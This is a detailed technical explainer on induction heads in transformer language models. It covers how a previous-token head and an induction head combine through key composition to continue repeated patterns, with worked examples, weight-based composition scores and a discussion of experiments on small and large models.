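# Induction heads: how two attention heads together produce an ability that neither has alone

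## Attention heads and the task of continuing a repeated pattern

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. In the standard case, it depends on a second component in an earlier layer, which copies information to the place where the induction head needs it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the pair in very small models, and researchers have since found similar pairs in much larger ones. The pair is among the best understood mechanisms in language models, so it is a good test case for studying abilities that no single part has.

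### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, the tokeniser in the Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* splits the surname "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". In training, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Each training example consists of a context (a list of tokens) and the token that comes next.

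For every context, the model produces one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so it is zero if that probability was 1 and about 10.8 if it was 1 in 50,000. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its computations, to reduce the average loss. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can later use them to measure when an internal structure first appeared.

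### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A standard layer has two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position without reference to the others. Apart from a normalisation step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essentially this form:

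$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what each layer added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits.

Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An early component can therefore leave information for a much later one, which is why Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write to and read from unrelated directions and not interact at all. The weights of both heads determine whether the later one reads what the earlier one wrote.

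Elhage and colleagues studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs, with at most two layers. They left out MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, which they call a major weakness of the work. This is a severe simplification, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it let them write out everything the small models compute as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits.

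### Where a head attends and what it moves

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x_i$ at each position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query encodes what kind of position the head should attend to, and each key encodes the features of its position that are compared with the query. The head takes the dot product of the current query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

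Written without the intermediate vectors, and leaving out a constant scaling factor, the whole operation comes down to two products of matrices:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. The first product, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, is the QK circuit, and it sets where the head attends. The second, $W_O W_V$, is the OV circuit, and it sets what the head writes once it attends there. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* puts the division in plain terms: the QK circuit governs which tokens information moves between, and the OV circuit governs what information moves.

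Elhage and colleagues justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. The heads compute only with their OV circuits, and the QK circuits affect the logits only through the frozen patterns.

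In the first layer, $x_j$ contains the embedding of the token at position $j$ and perhaps some information about the position itself. In the second layer, $x_j$ also contains whatever the first-layer heads added at that position.

### The induction task

Suppose a story mentions "Mr Dursley" in its opening sentence and some pages later reaches "Mr D". With the tokens above, the natural continuation is "urs", and after that "ley". The rule behind both steps is

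[A][B] … [A] → [B]

In the first step, A is " D" and B is "urs"; in the second, A is "urs" and B is "ley". The rule doesn't restrict what A and B can be, so it would work equally well for the first and last name of a person who doesn't appear in the training data, which is the example in the *Induction heads* walkthrough.

Famous names are poor evidence that a model follows this rule, because it may instead have learned during training that "urs" and "ley" tend to follow " D" in stories about wizards. A sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random and then repeated removes this doubt. Training statistics don't help predict either copy, since every token was equally likely to follow any other when the sequence was drawn. No model can predict the first copy better than chance, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 the average loss there cannot reliably fall below 10.8. In the second copy, a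 model that follows the rule can bring the loss close to zero from the second token onwards.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason for using random tokens. On ordinary text, a cruder kind of head can appear to follow the rule. It attends to any earlier token that might plausibly come next and copies it, whether or not that token ever followed the current one. In random text, no token is a more plausible continuation than any other, so such a head has no basis for choosing which one to copy.

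The test has hardly changed since. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) takes 1,000 commonly used tokens, repeats the sequence once, and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the position 999 places back, which holds the token that followed it last time. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses sequences of 60 random tokens over four prompts. Such sequences make the test clean, but they resemble almost nothing in a model's training data. A good result is strong evidence for the rule, but a model that does poorly may still apply it to ordinary prose.

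### What a model with one layer does instead

A transformer with no attention layers can only predict the next token from the current one. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another, so that it predicts "Obama" after "Barack".

One attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. These are patterns of the form A … B C, where a head at the current token B attends back to an earlier token A and raises the probability of C. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the probability of "mind". The head stores this skip-trigram in two separate halves, with the QK circuit linking "keep" to "in" and the OV circuit linking "keep" to "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it must therefore raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well. Elhage and colleagues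 often found bugs of this sort, which can be read directly from the multiplied-out weights, as can the skip-trigrams themselves.

One-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying from their context. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly engaged in copying, by a summary measure that Elhage and colleagues regard as imperfect. Some of this copying comes close to induction. The models' tokeniser represents " Ralph" with a leading space as one token, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

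But the head can do this only because its weights already link "R" with " Ralph". Similarly, a one-layer model at " D" might attend to an earlier "urs" if it had learned in training that "urs" is likely to follow. The weights contain no such link for two arbitrary tokens.

To follow the general rule, the head at the second A has to pick out the position just after the first A. In a one-layer model, the key at that position comes from B and perhaps from B's place in the sequence, so it does not indicate that A came before. Attending a fixed distance back does not help either, since repeats can come at any distance. Elhage and colleagues show that a head in a one-layer model can attend to either the present or the previous token, but its output goes into the prediction and there is no later head to use it.

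### Two heads and one name

A model with two layers can split the task between two heads. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "urs" then contains the information that " D" came before. The induction head uses key composition to match the current " D" against this information, attends to "urs", and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. The induction head must be in a later layer because it needs the previous-token head's output. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) analyses a small transformer in which the previous-token heads formed in the first layer and the induction heads in the second.

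Elhage and colleagues had used the term "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues replaced this with a definition. An induction head is a head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- *Prefix matching*: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (or of the last few tokens), which is the one that would come next if the pattern repeated.
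- *Copying*: the head's output increases the logit of the token it attends to.

Prefix matching concerns the head's QK circuit, and copying concerns its OV circuit. Real heads show both properties to varying degrees, though Olsson and colleagues report a clear subset that scores far above chance. They chose a definition that covers only what the head does, not how it comes to attend to the right place, because analysing weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. A researcher can therefore identify an induction head without locating the previous-token head it relies on.

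The name "induction head" has been used inconsistently. Olsson and colleagues write that a pair of heads implements induction heads, and a few lines later they give the name to the second head alone. It is clearer to call only the second head the induction head and the two together the induction circuit. The ability to continue a repeated pattern comes from the circuit as a whole. Barez and colleagues also note that the induction head alone is not sufficient.

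Experiments that remove the earlier heads from larger models support the same conclusion, though the recent figures are weaker evidence than they appear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and accuracy on synthetic induction fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads instead left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, but this is weak evidence because removing random heads caused a larger change, raising accuracy to 2.20%.

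The two-head account is also a simplification. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* took a two-layer attention-only model and fed its induction heads the wrong text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Letting through only the information that the two-head account calls for recovered 35% of the difference. A looser account, which also included the other first-layer heads and the last three tokens, recovered 86%. The previous-token head was still the main source of the keys, but not the only one.

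### How researchers found the circuit

In their December 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues credit co-author Chris Olah with discovering induction heads. They report that a few second-layer heads in a two-layer model first stood out because their weights read unusually strongly from one first-layer head. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, these heads often attended back to earlier instances of the token that would come next. Because one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, the researchers then tested a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

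Olsson and colleagues followed in March 2022 with a study of 34 transformers during training. They took the name from inductive reasoning, because an induction head predicts that B will follow A if it did so earlier. Their larger claim was that induction heads, which form in a short stretch early in training, might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction as its context grows. They rate their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but correlational in large ones.

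Both papers worked backwards from trained models that could already continue repeated patterns. Elhage and colleagues hoped this kind of research could go further, "perhaps even anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models". That would mean working in the other direction, predicting an ability from a model's weights before anyone has seen it. For induction heads, the question is whether someone who had never seen a model repeat a sequence could examine the weights of a head that copies the previous token and a head in the layer above, and predict what the two would do together.

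## How key composition joins the two heads

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so it can use an earlier head's output in three ways. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition. The standard induction circuit relies on key composition.

### Query, key and value composition

- *Query composition*: the later head computes its query from what the earlier head wrote at the current position. This changes what the later head matches against.
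- *Key composition*: the later head computes its keys from what the earlier head wrote at the positions it might attend to. This changes what those positions offer for matching.
- *Value composition*: the later head computes its values from what the earlier head wrote. This changes what the later head moves, but not where it attends.

In each case a product of two matrices describes the connection. If the earlier head writes through $W_O^{(1)}$ and the later head computes its keys through $W_K^{(2)}$, then $W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}$ gives the effect of the earlier head's output on the later head's keys. If this product is zero, the keys don't depend on the earlier head at all. (The composition score condenses the size of such products into one number.)

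In value composition, a first-layer head moves information from one position to a second, and a second-layer head moves it on to a third. If the two heads have attention patterns $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$, and each has an OV circuit $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, then the chain has the attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and the OV circuit $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. This is the form of a single head, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

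Two previous-token heads in successive layers make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. In an exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Elhage and colleagues published their paper, the reader builds one by hand from two heads that can each copy four numbers. The earlier head copies four numbers from the previous token. The later head copies three more from the previous token, plus one that the earlier head had already copied there from the token before it. The pair therefore uses seven eighths of its capacity on the previous token and one eighth on the token before that.

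Two layers of 12 heads contain 144 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads across the layers, but these mattered little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. They froze the attention patterns and found that the loss depended only slightly on one head passing on another's output. Because the patterns were fixed, this test measured the effect of value composition but not of query or key composition.

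A virtual head also can't solve the induction task. In the sequence A B C A, a first-layer head's attention score from the last A to B stays the same if another token replaces the first A. Chaining two such heads through value composition doesn't help, because each head's attention pattern still depends only on pairs of tokens. With key composition, the second-layer head's score for B can change, because the key at B also depends on the token before B.

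### The term that does the matching

Writing out the attention score of a second-layer head shows exactly what key composition adds. For simplicity, suppose that the only first-layer head is a previous-token head, and that all its attention goes to the token just before. After the first layer, the residual stream at position $j$ is

$$x'_j = x_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

where $x_j$ is the embedding of the token at $j$. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ as the QK circuit of the second-layer head, its score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is $x_i'^{\top} W_{QK}\, x'_j$. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

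| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ | the current token with the token at $j$ |
| $x_i^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$ | the current token with the token before $j$ |
| $(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{i-1})^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ | the token before the current one with the token at $j$ |
| $(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{i-1})^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$ | the token before the current one with the token before $j$ |

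A one-layer model has only the comparison in the top row. Induction needs the comparison between the current token and the token before $j$, which key composition provides. If the first layer has 12 heads instead of one, the same expansion has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. These terms cover every way the first layer can affect the second head's attention score, but they don't show which ones a trained model uses.

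Elhage and colleagues write the key-composition term as

$$\text{Id} \otimes A_{\text{prev}} \otimes W, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The symbol $\otimes$ separates operations that act on different things: $\text{Id}$ and $A_{\text{prev}}$ act on positions, while $W$ acts on token identities. $\text{Id}$, the identity, means that the query uses the token at the current position. $A_{\text{prev}}$, the attention pattern of the previous-token head, means that each key uses the token one position back. $W$ assigns a score to every pair of tokens. In words, the whole term is: "Compare the current token with the token before each position, and raise the attention score where they match."

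For this to produce induction, $W$ must have high scores on its diagonal, where each token is compared with itself, and low scores elsewhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $W$ has 2.5 billion entries, but they all come from heads that typically work with 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64 and it can only approximate this pattern. The comparison is in effect between short codes for the tokens, so two tokens with similar codes will partly match.

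The token at $j$ doesn't appear in the key-composition term. Olsson and colleagues note that its identity is largely irrelevant to where an induction head attends, since only the token before it matters for the match. They also tested whether shifted keys are what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at each position with the key one position earlier:

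$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number each head learns, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. One-layer models otherwise develop little in-context learning, but they developed it with this change. This is good evidence for the account above, because the change provides shifted keys and little else. It also means induction needs two heads only because a standard transformer has no other way to shift its keys.

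### A worked example

Take the sequence A B C A again. Each position stores its own token and, after the first layer, the token before it:

| Position | Own token | Stored previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 (current) | A | C |

The induction head's query at position 4 is "A". Suppose that a match with a stored previous token adds 5 to the attention score and that everything else adds 0. Only position 2 has "A" as its stored previous token, so the four scores are 0, 5, 0 and 0. The softmax turns them into an attention weight on B of

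$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx 0.98$$

and the other three positions share the remaining 0.02. The query must match the stored previous tokens and not the positions' own tokens. If it matched own tokens, the head would attend to positions 1 and 4, which both contain A.

Without the previous-token head, no key matches the induction head's query, so all four scores are 0 and every position, including B, gets an attention weight of 0.25.

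The two heads can also be partly formed. Let $a$ be how strongly the previous-token head writes the previous token, and $b$ how strongly the induction head matches against it, where 1 is full strength. The score for a match is then $5ab$. The strengths multiply because $W$ contains the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, so halving either strength halves the score.

| Previous-token head ($a$) | Induction head's matching ($b$) | Score for a match | Attention on B |
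|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

With both heads at a tenth of their strength, the score is a hundredth of its full value and attention is hardly above chance. A perfect induction head with no previous-token head does no better than chance either. (The same product affects how fast training can build the pair.)

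The example has only four positions, which makes a high attention weight easier to reach. In a context of 512 tokens, a score of 5 would give B an attention weight of only about 0.23, because the other 511 positions each take a small share. To reach 0.98, the match would have to add about 10. When nothing matches, the induction heads in the models of Elhage and colleagues attend to a special token at the start of the text and have no effect on the prediction.

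### From attention to the prediction

Once the induction head attends to B, its OV circuit has to raise the logit for B. The full path from the attended token to the logits is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits. This product is another table with a row and a column for every token, and its diagonal has to be large and positive for copying.

To continue the example, suppose A, B and C are the whole vocabulary and the head adds 5 times its attention on a token to that token's logit. With both heads at full strength, B's logit rises by 4.90, A's by 0.07 and C's by 0.03. If nothing else affects the logits, the model gives B a probability of 0.98. With both heads at half strength, that probability is 0.68.

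Without the previous-token head, the model does worse than guessing. Attention spreads evenly over the four positions, and A occupies two of them, so A's logit rises by 2.5 and those of the other two tokens rise by 1.25 each. The model gives A a probability of 0.64 and B only 0.18. The OV circuit still copies as before, but the head attends to every position equally, so it mainly promotes the most common token in the context.

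After the first layer, position 2 contains both "B" and the stored previous token "A". The induction head's keys have to use the stored "A", but its values have to ignore it, or the head would promote A as well as B when it copies. The circuit therefore needs key composition with the previous-token head and works best without value composition.

In a real model, the induction head's output is one of many contributions to the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. On the two-head account, learned statistics contribute to the logits of both continuations, and the induction head adds only to the logit of "athan".

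### Matching on more than one token

One preceding token is often not enough to settle what comes next. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of "the" and "San", which can have several different successors within a single text. Consider the sequence

X A B Y A C X A

The last A has two earlier copies, one followed by B and one by C. With a score of 5 for each match, the basic circuit gives B and C an attention weight of 0.49 each. The token before the last A is X, which also came before the A that preceded B, so it resolves the tie in favor of B.

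To use this information, the head needs another term, in which the query includes the token one position back and each key includes the token two positions back. In the notation above, this term is $A_{-1} \otimes A_{-2} \otimes W$, and it involves both query and key composition. If this second match adds another 5, B's score is 10 and C's is 5, and the attention on B rises to 0.99.

Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, and they presume it serves this purpose. They later corrected an error in their analysis of the two-layer model they had studied most closely. The model was less simple than they had reported, because two of its induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the causal scrubbing results on another two-layer model, where a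 looser account also did better than the simplest one.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models match similar tokens, and even abstract features, as well as identical tokens. Such a head would continue A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. Changing $W$ would be enough for the first half of this, matching A with A\*. But the researchers could not fully reverse-engineer these heads, because the heads occur in large models with MLPs.

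### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Some models can reach the same behaviour without a previous-token head. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so that its residual stream records where each token stands as well as what it is. A head can then copy a position from one place to another like any other information. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses this for a second kind of induction, which they call pointer arithmetic. On the sequence A B C A, it works as follows:

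1. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the same token, at position 1. It copies the position "1" into the residual stream at position 4.
2. The induction head computes its query from this copied position and moves it forward by one, to "2".
3. The query matches the key at position 2, and the head copies B as before.

The earlier head in this route is a duplicate-token head, and the induction head uses query composition, since the information it needs is at the current position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, a 2024 paper, compares the two routes in detail. They use the same two kinds of information in opposite order:

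| | Key composition | Query composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends by | position (one back) | token identity (an earlier copy) |
| Earlier head writes | the previous token's identity | the earlier copy's position |
| Later head matches by | token identity | position (one after the copy) |

Moving a position forward by one is easy if the model represents positions as waves. Suppose that position $n$ corresponds to the pair $(\cos \omega n, \sin \omega n)$ for some frequency $\omega$. Rotating this pair by the angle $\omega$ gives the pair for position $n+1$. The dot product of the rotated pair with the pair for position $m$ is

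$$\cos\left(\omega(n + 1 - m)\right)$$

which is largest when $m = n+1$. One wave repeats itself, so a head needs several frequencies to pick out a single position. A rotation is a linear operation, which means that the head's query and key matrices can carry it out.

The duplicate-token head would tend to attend to its own position, because the token most similar to the current one is the current one itself. The exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread solve this by giving the head extra dimensions that lower its score for that position.

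*Induction heads*, the illustrated walkthrough, notes that induction heads seem to form less easily through query composition, though much of this is due to architecture. Models that use position only to compute queries and keys, as those of Elhage and colleagues do, never add positions to the residual stream, and neither do models with rotary position encoding. An earlier head in such a model therefore has no ready-made position to copy. A transformer can work out positions for itself to some extent, so forming induction heads this way is possible in theory, but the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that any such model does it.

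GPT-2 appears to have the parts for both routes. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three duplicate-token heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, one of which attends less to earlier copies the further away they are. This doesn't prove that any induction head uses them. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper on communication between layers, describes the other route, in which a previous-token head in layer 4 of GPT-2 connects to an induction head in layer 5 through key composition.

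The later head counts as an induction head in either case, but someone searching the weights for a previous-token head and strong key composition would miss the pointer-arithmetic route.

### How trained models build the circuit

In a small enough model, every part of the standard circuit is visible in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each input was a list of items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The model had to give that item's label. Because there were only 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could show the model's complete behaviour in a few tables.

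In the first layer, the large weights paired each position with the one before it. In the second layer, they paired each token with the copy of the same token that the first head had written. These second-layer weights form the matrix $W$ from the key-composition term, which was close to the ideal, with most of its weight on the diagonal. The output weights also paired each token with itself, as copying requires.

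Muşat and colleagues then built a simplified version of the model, in which each head's output has its own separate part of the residual stream. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, training can change this model in only 19 independent ways. In practice, only three of the 19 quantities ended up large:

- the first head's attention from each label to the item before it
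- the second head's match between the final item and the item stored at each label
- the output of the label that the second head attends to

Another of the 19 quantities would have let the second head pass on what the first had retrieved, which is called value composition, but it stayed small during training. When the researchers allowed only the three large quantities to change, the induction head formed just as well and slightly sooner. However, the task leaves little room for anything else, because looking up a label is the only way to succeed at it.

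The mechanism is more complicated in models trained on ordinary text, and Barez and colleagues note that it becomes more complex as models gain layers and MLPs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small language model with two previous-token heads in its first layer and two induction heads in its second. The paper also includes in the circuit a first-layer head that attends to the current token, which is not part of the idealised account.

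In models with about a billion parameters, recent experiments support the division of labour between earlier and later heads, though more clearly in some models than in others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* selected one set of heads in Pythia 1B for previous-token attention and another for induction. The two sets had no heads in common, yet removing either brought accuracy on synthetic induction close to zero. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the sets partly overlapped. The result for OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token, is also hard to interpret. Removing eight previous-token heads cut its accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing randomly chosen heads cut it to 1.30%, so most of the drop may have had nothing to do with induction.

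The evidence for the later heads is stronger. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on synthetic sequences that they had to learn to predict from the context. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance, so something other than the induction heads must account for its remaining accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

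The parts of the attention score that matter depend on the type of model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. At a hidden position, the current token is only a placeholder, so comparing it with earlier tokens would be useless. The models instead use first-layer heads that copy information from the neighbouring tokens, with previous-token heads for the left side and next-token heads for the right. In one representative run, removing the previous-token head or the next-token head caused by far the largest drops in induction.

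The induction heads in these models get both their queries and their keys from the first layer. For the left side, they compare the token before the gap with the token before each possible source (the bottom row of the table of four terms). This kind of comparison, with the same first-layer pathway supplying the query and the key, made the largest contribution to their attention. The components are the same as in an ordinary language model, but a search for key composition alone would miss the connection through the queries.

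## Measuring composition from the weights

The connection between two heads is a product of their weight matrices, so a researcher can compute it without giving the model any text. For key composition the product is $W_{QK}W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head and $W_{QK}$ to the later one. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, this product has about 590,000 entries. Elhage and colleagues condense it into one number, the composition score:

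$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

For query composition, $W_{QK}^{\top}$ takes the place of $W_{QK}$. For value composition, the later head's own OV circuit does.

### What the score measures

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, interpret it as the typical length of the matrix's output when the inputs favour no direction over any other. The numerator therefore measures how much of a typical signal remains after passing through both circuits. The denominator corrects for the overall size of the two matrices, because otherwise a head with large weights would seem to be connected to everything. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

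The simplest case is a pair of heads that each use a single direction. Suppose the earlier head reads direction $v$ and writes direction $u$, while the later head's keys read direction $k$ and its queries read direction $q$. Then $W_{OV} = uv^{\top}$ and $W_{QK} = qk^{\top}$, and the score is

$$\frac{\lVert q\,(k^{\top}u)\,v^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert qk^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert uv^{\top}\rVert_F} = \frac{|k^{\top}u|}{\lVert k\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert} = |\cos\theta|$$

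where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction written and the direction read. If they are the same direction, the score is 1, and if they are perpendicular, it is 0.

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular, and their squared cosine averages $1/d$. With 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square score is therefore $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Unconnected heads would get about this score by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most of the heads they examined composed much less than random matrices would.

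A real head typically uses 64 directions, some much more strongly than others. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into one-direction pieces like those above and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The squared score is then a weighted average of the squared cosines between every written direction and every read direction, with weights that depend on the squared strengths. For random heads, each squared cosine still averages 1/768, so the baseline score stays at about 0.036.

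The highest possible score depends on how many directions the heads use. If two heads use the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, the score is only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, because each written direction matches just one of the 64 read directions. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* proposes that a score should equal 1 whenever the later head reads everything the earlier one writes, but the standard score doesn't meet this condition. The number of directions also affects what counts as a high score. If each head uses a single direction, about one random pair in six scores above 0.05. For heads with 64 equally strong directions, a formula from Yamagiwa and colleagues implies that nearly all random scores fall within 0.001 of the baseline, so 0.05 would be very unusual.

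Because of the weighting, a few strong directions can dominate the score. For example, suppose an earlier head writes two perpendicular directions with strengths 10 and 1, and a later head reads only one of them. The score is 0.995 if it reads the strong direction and 0.10 if it reads the weak one. These scores are reasonable if both directions carry signals equally often. But Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the vectors in a real residual stream favour some directions, so a strong direction may rarely carry a signal while a weak one often does.

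The score also doesn't measure the connection's overall strength. Scaling a matrix changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the weak pair of heads in the earlier worked example, which did hardly better than chance, gets the same composition score as the full-strength pair. A high score means the two heads are lined up, but their connection may still be too weak to matter.

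### The correction to the 2021 diagram

A diagram of these scores first drew Elhage and colleagues' attention to the induction heads in their two-layer model. It showed key composition between these heads and one first-layer head, and nothing else of note. Chris Olah later reported that the diagram was wrong because of a bug in a software library the team had written to handle this kind of matrix efficiently.

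Written out in full, the product in the numerator is $W_Q^{\top}W_K W_O W_V$, a 768 × 768 matrix. Moving a factor from one end of the product to the other gives a matrix of only 64 × 64, which is much quicker to work with. The shortcut is valid for the eigenvalues of a product and for its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), but not for its Frobenius norm. The library applied it to the norm anyway, and so computed either

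$$\lVert W_K W_O W_V W_Q^{\top}\rVert_F \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert W_V W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O\rVert_F$$

In the single-direction case, the correct numerator is $|k^{\top}u|\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$, but both of the library's versions reduce to $|k^{\top}u|\,|v^{\top}q|$. The extra factor, $v^{\top}q$, compares what the earlier head reads with what the later head's query reads. If the written and read directions, $u$ and $k$, have a cosine of 0.9, the correct score is 0.9 regardless of what the query reads. The library's score is 0.81 if $v$ and $q$ also have a cosine of 0.9, but 0.045 if their cosine is 0.05.

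Induction needs both factors to be large, because the query has to read the current token in the same way that the previous-token head read the earlier one. Olah says the accidental measure shows how much the later head's query uses the subspace that the earlier head moved data into. He notes that this is exactly what an induction head should do, so the measure responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

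In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but there was also more composition, mainly between two of the induction heads and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The accident suggests a limit to finding unknown abilities this way. The measure that picked out induction so cleanly was a test for something close to induction, and a researcher would have had little reason to choose it without already suspecting that a head might compare like with like. The intended score requires far fewer assumptions, but it finds more connections and doesn't show which of them matter or what they do. Comparing like with like seems general enough that a researcher might test for it without having thought of induction, but researchers could still test only for operations that someone had thought of.

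### Testing for matching and copying

A head can have a high composition score with almost any relation between tokens. Its score could be just as high if it matched each token with an unrelated one instead of with itself. Elhage and colleagues therefore used eigenvalues to check that the heads do what induction requires. An eigenvector of a matrix is an input that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix rescales it.

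The test for copying uses the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which maps the attended token to the logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. For instance, plural words might raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones. The test for matching is the same but uses the matrix $W$ from the key-composition term. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In the two-layer model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head, so these heads fell in an extreme corner of the researchers' plot of all heads by the two measures.

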